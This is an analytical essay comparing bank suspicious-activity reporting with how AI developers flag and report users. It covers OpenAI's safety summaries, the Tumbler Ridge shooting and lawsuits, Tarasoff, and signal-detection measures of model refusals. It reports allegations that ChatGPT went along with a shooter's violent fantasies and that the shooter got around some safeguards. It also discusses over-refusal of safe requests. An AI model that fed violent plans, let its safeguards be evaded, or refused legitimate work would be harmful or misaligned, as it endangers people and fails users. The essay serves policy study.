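A bank keeps years of records about a customer, unlike an assistant with no memory across chats. To catch money laundering, which means passing criminal money through accounts until it looks legitimate, the law requires the bank to compare new transactions with those records and report any that look suspicious. Because banks must report on little more than suspicion, their experience shows what happens when a low threshold for reporting applies to almost everybody.

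### What a bank has to do

An American bank checks the identity of each new customer and, for a company, finds out who owns it. It then works out what activity to expect, such as cash deposits of about $3,000 a week from a café. Software monitors the account and raises an alert if something doesn't fit, such as deposits of $9,500 on three consecutive days. An employee examines the alert and may ask the café's owner about the money. If the activity still seems suspicious, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the US Treasury.

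The bank generally has 30 days from first noticing the facts to file a report, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. It must not tell the customer about the report, since a launderer who knew of it could move the money. British law has a similar ban on "tipping off".

According to FinCEN's summary of the rules, one ground for reporting a transaction is that it is unusual for the customer and the bank "knows of no reasonable explanation" for it after examining the facts. If the café's owner has just sold a van and can show the receipt, that explanation may leave the bank with nothing to report.

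Banks ask everyone for basic details, and few people take offence at showing a passport when everyone else has to. Questions about where money came from go mainly to customers with risky businesses or unusual transactions. Regulators want checks to depend more on risk. In November 2026, FinCEN proposed to stop requiring banks to identify a company's owners again each time it opens another account. Under the same proposal, banks may still ask for more information about owners when it would help them deal with a risk, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). An assistant's developer could similarly check an account once and save probing questions for requests that contain a warning sign.

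### How many reports the authorities use

American businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. Banks and other deposit-takers filed 2.8 million of them. Britain's National Crime Agency received 866,616 in the year to March 2025, more than four-fifths of them from the banking sector, according to its *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

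Nobody has a good figure for how many of these reports are useful. Congress's auditors found that law enforcement gave FinCEN only limited data on the subject, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022). The most direct estimate comes from *Getting to Effectiveness*, an industry survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks. The surveyed banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up questions from investigators. If that rate held for all the surveyed banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

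The lobby group wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that wrote it. But government figures also suggest that few reports contribute directly to a case. FinCEN figures show that about 20,000 reports in 2025, or 0.4% of the year's total, named people under investigation in five FBI programmes, including those on complex financial crime and terrorism. Other agencies use the reports too, so the full share must be higher.

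Reports seem to be more useful for investigating known suspects than for starting new cases. Of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service opened in 2025, 88.6% had a main subject who already appeared in at least one report from a bank or other business. Only 11.7% of their cases began with such a report. Investigators who have a suspect can search millions of old filings, so a report that nobody reads when it is filed may help years later. In the UK, reports helped the authorities with 36%, by value, of the assets they denied to suspected criminals in the year to March 2023, according to the government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 Outcomes Progress Report*.

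A separate American rule requires banks to report any cash transaction over $10,000. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had opened only about 5.4% of these reports in FinCEN's main search system over ten years. The figure is sometimes cited in arguments about suspicion, although banks file these reports without needing to suspect anyone.

### Why banks report too much

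*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) attributes over-reporting to the way governments punish banks. In its model, a bank examines a transaction, gets an imperfect signal of whether it is laundering, and decides whether to file a report. The government sees the report but can't tell how suspicious the bank was, because a short form doesn't convey everything the bank knows. The government fines the bank if it later uncovers laundering that the bank didn't report, but never fines it for reporting an honest customer.

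Let *c* be the cost of filing a report, *F* the fine, and *d* the chance that the government uncovers an unreported case of laundering. A bank that has examined a transaction and thinks it has a probability *p* of being laundering will report it if

*p* > *c* / (*dF*).

Doubling the fine halves this threshold, but it doesn't make the bank any better at recognising launderers.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 transactions are money laundering and the bank's signal is right 90% of the time. The signal flags 90 of the 100, along with 990 honest transactions, so a flagged transaction has an 8.3% chance of being laundering, compared with 0.11% for the rest. The table assumes that a report costs $50 and that the government uncovers one in ten unreported cases.

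| Fine for a missed case | Bank reports if *p* is above | Reports | Share that are laundering |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 50% | 0 | – |
| $10,000 | 5% | 1,080 | 8.3% |
| $1 million | 0.05% | 10,000 | 1% |

At the highest fine, the bank reports every transaction, so the government learns no more than if it had received no reports. Takáts calls this crying wolf. As fines increase, prosecutions first rise and then fall back to where they started.

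In the full model, the government also chooses how hard to investigate. When laundering becomes more harmful, the best fine goes down, because the government is already searching harder for missed cases, which also puts pressure on the bank. Cheaper reporting can also cause problems. With a fine of $100,000, cutting the cost of a report from $50 to $5 would be enough to make the bank in the example report everything. Thomson Reuters expects AI agents to produce a surge in filings for banks, which could add noise but little intelligence.

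In the 2006 version of the paper, Takáts recommends lowering fines and charging banks a fee for each report, which the government could refund to the industry as a whole. He also notes that American fines and reports had climbed steeply while money-laundering prosecutions fell after 1999. This fits the model, but prosecutions can fall for many other reasons, and he admits the evidence is scattered.

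Later findings are mixed. Unger and van Waarden (2009), in *Attempts to Dodge Drowning in Data*, conclude that reporting rose and the quality of information fell in most countries, though not in the Netherlands. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) studied Italian banks before and after inspections by the authorities and found that inspected banks filed more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Both results fit the model, in which pressure helps until it becomes excessive, but that flexibility makes the model hard to refute.

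American law gives banks a further incentive to report. According to the FFIEC examiners' manual, *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, the law protects a bank from civil liability even if the customer it reports is innocent. Takáts mentions that one report wrongly linked Bob Dole, a former presidential candidate, to money laundering.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

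American regulators now agree that banks do a lot of useless work. In October 2025, FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the main banking regulators, listed several things that banks need not do:

- They need not report a transaction just because it is close to $10,000. They need some reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash-reporting rule.
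- They need not carry out a separate review of a customer after each report to see whether the suspicious activity has continued. FinCEN had suggested in 2000 that banks report continuing activity every 90 days, and over time people came to treat this as a requirement to review.
- They need not write down why they decided against filing a report. If they choose to, a short statement will usually do.

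All of this corrected habits that banks had developed to protect themselves, without changing the law. The third point also contrasts sharply with the pharmacist's position, since the DEA expects pharmacists to record in writing how they resolved each red flag. A bank that has to justify only its decisions not to report will find reporting easier.

In April 2026, FinCEN proposed judging banks' programmes by how well they work, "rather than mere technical compliance". In July, the Federal Reserve proposed concentrating enforcement on "significant or systemic" failures, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). These proposals are close to Takáts's advice, because a bank that doesn't expect punishment for one honest mistake has less reason to report everything. But large penalties remain possible. In fiscal 2025, FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties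 on three businesses, including TD Bank.

A British bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent before going ahead, which gives it a defence against a money-laundering charge. Banks can let small payments through without asking, and in January 2023 the government raised the limit for these from £250 to £1,000. The agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* says that requests fell with "no marked impact on the volume of assets denied", while refusals increased significantly. The total value of assets denied was never likely to fall much, since the change mainly removed requests about small sums, but it freed staff to look at larger ones. The government raised the limit again in July 2025, to £3,000.

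### Customers who lose their accounts

A bank can also protect itself by closing risky customers' accounts. The extra monitoring and possible fines may cost the bank more than it earns from such an account. Congress's auditors surveyed banks near the Mexican border for a 2018 report and estimated that 80% had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. Many businesses there handle a lot of cash or trade across the border, so their ordinary activity resembles the activity that the software is designed to flag.

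Charities that send money to war zones and firms that transfer migrants' wages home have a similar problem. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with their banks. Delayed transfers were much more common than account closures, which affected about 6%, but a delay can leave a clinic without fuel. Published totals of closed accounts are a poor measure of the harm because they often include accounts closed for dormancy or unpaid debts.

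The secrecy rule makes closures harder to challenge. If a report led to the closure, the bank can't say so, and the customer may receive a letter that gives no reason. The café's owner could have produced the receipt for the van, but never learns that anyone wanted to see it.

New British rules require banks to give 90 days' notice and a specific reason when they close an account opened since 28 April 2026. The rules have exceptions, including for suspected serious crime, so customers whom a bank wrongly suspects may still get no explanation. In the United States, an August 2025 executive order directed regulators to stop banks from dropping customers over their politics, religion or lawful business, but this does little for a shopkeeper whose cash deposits set off an alert.

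### When the customer may be the victim

Banks also question people to protect them. In 2018, a fraudster told Fiona Philipp and her husband that he worked for Britain's financial regulator alongside the National Crime Agency, and persuaded them to move £700,000 to "safe accounts" in the United Arab Emirates. A police officer came to their home and warned them about the fraud, according to Wedlake Bell's *Quincecare Duty Redefined* (2023), but Mrs Philipp still went to a branch of Barclays and authorised the payments.

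Mrs Philipp's husband falsely told the cashier that he had dealt with the receiving company before. Fraudsters often coach people to give a story like this, and may also tell them that the bank's own staff are under investigation. Barclays then phoned Mrs Philipp before each payment to check that she had requested it and wanted to proceed, and she said yes both times. Any customer who had made the request would say yes, whether or not she was being deceived, so the calls could confirm her identity but could hardly detect the fraud.

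Branch staff now have better questions to ask, such as whether anyone has told the customer what to say to the bank. A coached customer can lie in reply, but she doesn't want to lose her money, and learning from the question that fraudsters give people scripts may make her stop. If staff still think a fraudster is directing her, they can call the police to the branch under a scheme called the Banking Protocol.

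Mrs Philipp sued, arguing that Barclays should not have paid if it had reasonable grounds to believe she was being defrauded. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023). Lord Leggatt, writing for the court, held that if an account is in credit and the customer gives a clear instruction, the bank must carry it out promptly, whether or not the payment is wise, unless the contract says otherwise.

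Earlier cases had required banks to hold back a payment when an agent, such as a company director, seemed to be stealing from the customer. Leggatt explained that an agent has no authority to defraud the person he acts for, so the bank must check whether the customer really authorised the payment. Mrs Philipp had given the instruction herself, so Barclays did not need to check that she had authorised it. The court let her pursue a separate claim that Barclays had been too slow in trying to recover the money.

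Leggatt left it to regulators and Parliament to decide who should bear such losses. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of this kind of fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, though not for payments abroad like Mrs Philipp's. Since the same month, they have also been able to delay a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer. They normally have to tell the customer about the delay and explain why. Unlike a secret report, this lets an honest customer correct a mistake and gives a frightened one time to ask someone for advice.

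An assistant may meet the same kind of victim a little earlier. Suppose a user writes, "My bank keeps asking why I'm sending £20,000. What should I say so they don't block it?" The user could be a house buyer who is tired of security checks, a fraudster preparing a script, or somebody in Mrs Philipp's position. The assistant doesn't need to find out which. It can advise telling the bank the truth and list the documents that would support a house purchase. It can also give the warning that a victim most needs and that doesn't help a fraudster: no genuine police officer or bank asks people to move money to a "safe account" or lie about a payment.

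### Applying this to an assistant

A developer that flags conversations on weak suspicion will soon have the same problem as the authorities, with more reports than it can review carefully. If it handles 100 million conversations a day and flags one in a thousand, its reviewers receive 100,000 cases a day. At five minutes each, that is a day's work for more than 1,000 people. A company with 100 reviewers would have about 30 seconds per case, so its reviewers would spend as little time on someone describing a real plan as on a novelist.

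The National Crime Agency doesn't routinely tell banks what became of their reports, so a bank may go on reporting the same harmless pattern for years. An AI developer, by contrast, can tell its reviewers which flags turned out to be wrong. It can usually let the user respond to a flag too, although it may have to stay silent if warning the user would put someone in danger.

A developer could also adopt an equivalent of Takáts's fee for each report by checking a random sample of flags and counting the unjustified ones against the team or model that raised them, along with the dangerous cases it missed. If only missed cases counted, the safest policy for that team or model would be to flag more.

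The comparison has limits. A bank knows what a customer normally does, whereas many users ask an assistant about something because it is new to them. Because a bank is handling the customer's own money, English law also gives it little freedom to refuse, while an assistant has no such strict duty to answer.

Banks can also act first and investigate later because stolen money can sometimes be recovered. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN recovery programme. Its foreign partners froze about half and returned $95.5 million. An assistant that has explained how to fill a room with gas unnoticed cannot take the information back.

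## Tracking warning signs across chats and reporting users

Because an assistant can't take back an answer, it needs to recognise a harmful plan before the user asks for the last piece of information. That is hard when the requests are spread across different chats. Suppose a user complains on Monday that a flatmate has ruined their life, asks on Wednesday how heavily people sleep after a few drinks, and asks on Friday which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Each message has an ordinary explanation, and an assistant that sees only Friday's chat should simply answer, but anyone who read all three in a row would at least want to know more.

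An assistant that remembered everything would come to suspect many of its most regular users just because they had talked to it the longest. Suppose an innocent user has a one in 1,000 chance, in any given chat, of writing something that looks like a threat. The chance of at least one such remark is about 3% over 30 chats, but 39% over 500. The assistant therefore has to forget a worrying remark eventually, but only after keeping it long enough to connect it with a later request.

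### What OpenAI's safety summaries keep

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes safety summaries, which are short, factual notes about earlier chats that ChatGPT can use in later ones. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the notes, which cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

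ChatGPT is supposed to use a summary only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, so a note about a threat should not affect its answer to a question about train times. When a summary is relevant, ChatGPT may try to calm the user down, leave out harmful details or suggest something safer. OpenAI keeps the summaries separate from the memory that personalises ChatGPT's answers. It stores them "only for a limited time", but doesn't say how long that is. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary and how long the model should consider it.

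OpenAI tested the changes on simulated high-risk conversations and measured how often the model gave the intended safe response. The last column of the table is calculated from OpenAI's figures, as explained below.

| Test | Type of harm | Gain in safe responses | Highest possible rate before |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | Suicide and self-harm | 50% | 67% |
| One long conversation | Harm to others | 16% | 86% |
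| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Suicide and self-harm | 39% | 72% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Harm to others | 52% | 66% |

OpenAI published the gains but not the underlying rates, so readers can't tell how often the model still fails. A 50% gain could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, leaving the model failing seven times in ten, or from 60% to 90%. The 16% gain may be small only because the model was already doing well on those cases.

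No rate can exceed 100%, so a rate that rose by 52% must have started at 66% or less. ChatGPT therefore used to miss at least a third of the harm-to-others cases that ran across several conversations, or more than half if OpenAI meant percentage points. These cases were deliberately hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use could be very different.

OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, and they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is more worrying because errors carry over into later chats. A summary might record that a user threatened a flatmate when they were quoting a television drama, and OpenAI's announcement mentions no way for users to read or correct a summary. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without summaries, but we can't tell much from an average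 over everyday chats about the few people whose summary is wrong.

### From an automated flag to the police

A safety summary only changes what the model writes. To involve people, OpenAI uses a separate process, which OpenAI described in April 2026:

1. Automated tools scan conversations and accounts for signs of violence and other misuse.
2. A trained reviewer reads what the tools have flagged, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour. The reviewer can dismiss the case or escalate it.
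3. If the user has seriously broken the rules, OpenAI disables the account and may ban the user's other accounts. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and assesses the risk against structured criteria.
5. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

Most of OpenAI's enforcement actions, including bans for violence, involve only the company and the user. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI can refer a case even if the user has not spelled out a target, a method and a time.

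The word "credible" sets a standard of evidence that seems closer to reasonable belief than to the suspicion that obliges a bank to file a report. This higher standard should help OpenAI avoid the banks' problem of over-reporting.

The word "imminent" is harder to defend, because it concerns how soon the harm will happen. A therapist who decides that a patient isn't about to hurt anyone can usually reassess at the next appointment. But OpenAI bans the account, so it may no longer be able to monitor a user it has just judged too dangerous to keep as a customer. If the risk becomes imminent three months later, the company may have no way to notice.

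### The Tumbler Ridge case

In a case in British Columbia, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar in June 2025. Human reviewers considered whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for violating its usage policy but did not contact the police. Its vice president of global policy later wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026).

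On February 10, 2026, eight months after the ban, 18-year-old Van Rootselaar killed her mother and her 11-year-old stepbrother at their home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five children and an educator at the local secondary school, and finally herself. Newsday reports 25 injured, while the B.C. government (2026) reports 27.

Once her name was public, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account, which its system for detecting returning offenders had missed. OpenAI passed the account to the police. In April, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a letter to the community, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient".

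O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today, because it had since made its criteria more flexible. That is a significant admission, though it is easier to recognize which account deserved a referral after the killings. She dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter of February 26, so OpenAI may have begun using them before the attack. If so, it could have found the account by applying them to the people it had already banned. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, asked for something similar in March, when he wanted the company to review again every message it had flagged in the past year.

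The first lawsuits in California followed in April, when seven people affected by the shooting accused OpenAI and Altman of failing to warn the authorities and of aiding and abetting the attack (The Canadian Press' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C., families sue Altman and OpenAI over shooting*, 2026). Thirty more plaintiffs had joined them by September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation.

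British Columbia itself sued on September 21. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports that the province wants damages to cover its recovery costs and is seeking a court order to change how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The table separates what OpenAI has acknowledged from what the plaintiffs still have to prove.

| Point | OpenAI's account | Allegation |
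|---|---|---|
| The decision in June 2025 | It considered a referral, but the account did not meet its threshold | Safety staff recommended telling the police, and the company's leaders did not act on the advice |
| The second account | Its detection system missed it | OpenAI only deactivated the first account and did not permanently block the shooter |
| The chance to prevent the attack | It would refer the same account today | One telephone call to the police could have prevented the killings |
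| ChatGPT's answers | No comparable admission | ChatGPT went along with violent fantasies, and OpenAI aided and abetted the attack |

The allegation about the staff comes partly from a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the Canadian police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by lawyers for the plaintiffs, cites this report. Press reports also say the shooter got around some of ChatGPT's safeguards.

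No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI is liable. In September the company asked the California court to dismiss the lawsuits brought by victims and families, arguing that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

OpenAI also fought to keep the shooter's conversations secret. On December 3, US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on December 8, except for material about weapons and explosives, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The logs should help show how clear the warning was in June 2025. The order also matters to other users, because Corley found that OpenAI had failed to show that the law it relied on, the Stored Communications Act, applies to ChatGPT.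 That American law restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages.

### OpenAI's changes of October 2026

On October 30, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little more than two a day from a service with hundreds of millions of users. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't say how many of the referrals led to an arrest.

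OpenAI reports far more users over child exploitation, and its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. American law requires online services to report child abuse images they know about, and possessing the images is a crime. A reviewer who finds them doesn't have to predict what a person will do, as a reviewer must when referring someone over violence.

OpenAI linked to a news story about a farmer in Brazil as evidence that its referrals disrupt violent plans. Rijo reports that the man, aged 36, was accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on August 13, with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. These dates put his arrest in June, so the referral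 can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

The farmer's lawyer says the man is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the omission is a serious flaw regardless of his guilt, because the replies can change what a message means. For example, a request to continue a violent scene means something different if the chatbot has just written three pages of a thriller.

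Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes the new safeguards, which OpenAI said would begin to appear within weeks:

- If a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that the user could misuse.
- If a user seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming someone, ChatGPT can end the chat. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly.
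- All users will get vaguer answers about earlier mass attacks and their perpetrators, even on points that other websites cover.
- Teenagers will get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

OpenAI hasn't defined what counts as a warning sign, and says it is still working on how to recognise one reliably. Ending a chat is milder and easier to reverse than a ban, so it makes sense to do it on weaker evidence. But it may cut off someone who was talking themselves out of a bad idea, or someone with an innocent reason to fixate on violence for months, such as a crime novelist.

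*OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its limits on past attacks apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct an attack or compare in detail how much harm different attacks did, but people can still ask about warning signs and the effects on victims. ChatGPT has no reason to ask about intent here, because a historian and an admirer of the killer will get the same answer.

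An attacker can find this material elsewhere, so OpenAI may be more worried that a chatbot would feed an obsession by discussing earlier killers for hours, which a static web page can't do. That would be a reasonable basis for the rule, though the rule will still inconvenience researchers who study how to prevent attacks.

OpenAI can also contact a user's family. Since July, it has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. Its self-harm alerts have done poorly in outside tests. Testers for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen parent-linked accounts and received no alerts. Parents who rely on such alerts may be less watchful than parents who have never heard of them.

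### Tarasoff and the duty to warn

OpenAI chose its own standard for calling the police. The plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases say it had a legal duty to warn, a duty that has developed in American law mainly for therapists.

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, then released him because he seemed rational and promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

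Her parents sued, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that a therapist can owe a duty to a patient's intended victim. A therapist who determines that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, or should have determined it by the standards of the profession, must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or calling the police. The majority accepted that therapists would sometimes give needless warnings, but thought the lives that other warnings would save justified this.

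Justice William Clark dissented. He argued that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts if therapists might reveal them, which could lead to more violence. He also doubted that therapists could predict violence well enough for such a duty to work. Justice Stanley Mosk agreed with the result but would have applied the duty only to therapists who had actually predicted violence. California's legislature later also narrowed the duty, and since 1985 a therapist there has generally been liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

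Some evidence supports Clark's fear. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states that adopted such duties at different times, and estimated in 2014 that a mandatory duty to warn raised homicides by about 5%. A comparison between states can't rule out every other explanation, but the result gives reason to doubt that more warnings necessarily mean fewer deaths.

### Whether AI companies should have the same duty

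The case for a duty to report is simplest when a reviewer has already concluded that a user plans to kill someone. The company may be the only outsider who knows, and reporting the user takes little effort and could save a life. British Columbia makes this argument most strongly, claiming that "one telephone call" could have averted the Tumbler Ridge attack (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*).

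The *Tarasoff* case shows why it is hard to prove that a report would have saved lives. The psychologist called the police, and they released Poddar. A report saves lives only if the police respond well to it, so the effect of a call in June 2025 would have depended on how Canadian officers responded to a teenager's worrying chat log. Tarasoff could also have protected herself if somebody had warned her, but an AI company often won't know the identity of the person at risk, such as a user's flatmate.

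The company also knows less about the user than a therapist does. It has usually never met them, so it can't watch their face to tell a grim sense of humour from a plan. Real attackers are so rare that even a good detector would mostly flag harmless people, and a low standard for reporting would send the police to many of their homes. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, warns that users could face "police investigations or worse". The farmer in Brazil spent nearly eight weeks in custody, which was a terrible mistake if he is innocent, though the referral may have saved his son if he is guilty.

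Geist's main objection concerns privacy. A company can report only what it has read, so a duty to report encourages it to read more. He adds that the same standard would presumably cover emails, text messages and documents stored online, which together contain almost everything people write.

The level of knowledge that triggers the duty determines how much more of users' chats a developer would have to read. If the duty covered everything the developer should have known, as in the court's version of *Tarasoff*, the developer would have to monitor every user closely to avoid lawsuits. Mosk's version would cover only what the developer's staff had actually concluded. That would protect privacy much better, but it would give developers a reason to employ fewer reviewers, and doing so would rarely count as wilful blindness.

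A duty to report users may also stop them from confiding in the assistant. Many people have violent thoughts that frighten them but would never act on them, and some will tell a chatbot before they tell a doctor. If they keep quiet because they fear the police, the assistant can't direct them to help. Someone with a real plan has even more reason to keep quiet, so a well-publicised duty could drive away the users it was meant to catch. This effect may be weaker than it is for therapists, because OpenAI already reports some users and people still tell ChatGPT a great deal.

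On balance, a narrow duty to report seems justified when a human reviewer has concluded that a user seriously intends to kill or badly injure identifiable people, including a group such as the pupils of a school. Nobody should have to report a classifier's flag or an angry remark alone. The duty should apply even if the attack is not imminent, at least when the company is about to ban the user and will no longer be able to monitor them.

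Canadian law already lets professionals disclose some threats made in confidence. In *Smith v. Jones* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada let a psychiatrist disclose a defendant's plan to kill prostitutes in Vancouver, even though lawyer-client privilege covered their conversation. The court required a clear, serious and imminent danger, but held that a threat could be urgent enough without a particular date. It did not decide whether the psychiatrist had a duty to disclose the plan.

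Someone also has to decide whether each company may set its own threshold for reporting users. The B.C. government wants Canada-wide standards that say when AI companies must report a credible risk. Geist would first require companies to publish their standards and the number of users they report, and would have the government write uniform rules only if those standards proved too strict. Publishing this information would help under either plan, because nobody outside OpenAI can currently tell whether 200 referrals a quarter is too many or too few.

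OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months, with the first due in early 2027. The report would be far more useful if, besides a count of referrals, it included how many of the referred users the police considered dangerous, how many they found to be harmless, and how many people hurt somebody after OpenAI decided not to report them.

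## Measuring whether suspicion is calibrated

Even if OpenAI published how many attackers its reviewers had missed, a fall in that number could mean that the reviewers had become better at judging danger, or just that they were reporting more people. Similarly, an assistant that starts refusing more requests may have become better at recognizing unsafe ones, or just more inclined to refuse. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, can distinguish between these explanations if somebody has already labelled each request as safe or unsafe.

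### Stricter or more perceptive

A refusal of an unsafe request is a hit, and a refusal of a safe one is a false alarm. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses. In this section, *H* no longer stands for harm.

The theory assumes that every request looks dangerous to the model to some degree, and that the model refuses when the degree passes a cut-off. Safe and unsafe requests each form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. The function z turns a rate into a position on such a curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28. Two formulas then describe the model:

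*d'* = z(*H*) − z(*FA*)

*c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*FA*)]

Discriminability, *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. The response criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between those centres. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

| Model | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
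| Update A | 95% | 18% | 2.56 | −0.36 |
| Update B | 95% | 5% | 3.29 | 0 |

After either update, the model refuses 95% of unsafe requests. Update A only makes it refuse more requests of every kind, whereas Update B makes it better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.

Like the threshold, the best value of *c* depends on the base rate and on how much harm each mistake does, so it need not be zero. If 1% of users mean harm, and misuse would do 20 times as much harm as helping an honest user does good, a model with a *d'* of 2.56 does best with a *c* of about 0.62. It then refuses about 74% of the malicious users and 3% of the honest ones.

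### What a system prompt changes

Developers often try to adjust a model's caution through the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the user's message. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tests the effect of this on 13 models. It uses eight kinds of prompt, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing harmful requests or clarifying unclear ones. Each kind has three levels of clarity. A vague prompt might contain only "Be safety-first when responding", an explicit one gives conditions for refusing, and the third level adds what to do in doubtful cases.

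The prompts moved *c* far more than *d'*. Average *c* was 0.553 under the "Answer" prompts and 0.302 under the "Refuse" prompts, and it was lower under "Refuse" for all 13 models. For a model with a *d'* of 2.4, that shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and refusals of safe ones from 4.0% to 6.7%. More detailed instructions also lowered *c*, from 0.506 at the vaguest level to 0.363 at the most detailed, while *d'* went from 2.36 to 2.41, a difference that was not statistically significant.

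The "Clarify" prompts, with instructions such as "Check ambiguous intent before proceeding", raised the share of responses that asked for clarification from 32.3% to 47.4% but did not improve discrimination. Average *d'* was 2.28, slightly below the 2.46 under "Answer" prompts.

That result is weaker evidence against asking than it seems, because the *d'* calculation counts a question as a non-refusal. A model that asks a would-be poisoner a good question gets the same score as one that provides the recipe. The test also scored only the model's first response, so no model could use the answer to its question. Ten open-weight models supplied over 99% of the responses, and about three-quarters of their test items concern conflicting instructions rather than dangerous requests, so many of the extra questions may have had nothing to do with a user's intent.

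The results for frontier models are particularly uncertain. To save money, Gupta and Tanwisuth based these models' *d'* on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.08, GPT-6 Astra 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.88, but only eight of the 28 requests that all the models shared were unsafe. A model that always refused seven of those eight and never refused the other would have a *d'* about 1.3 lower than one that always refused all eight. That difference is larger than the gap between Gemini and either of the other two models.

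A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, did the first round of labelling without seeing the requests. One human rater checked 105 responses from the frontier models and agreed with the final automated labels on 68.6% of them. They agreed on 14 of the 15 responses the rater called clarifications, but on only five of the 27 the rater called safe help. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that both the rater and the automated judge had sometimes misapplied the definitions.

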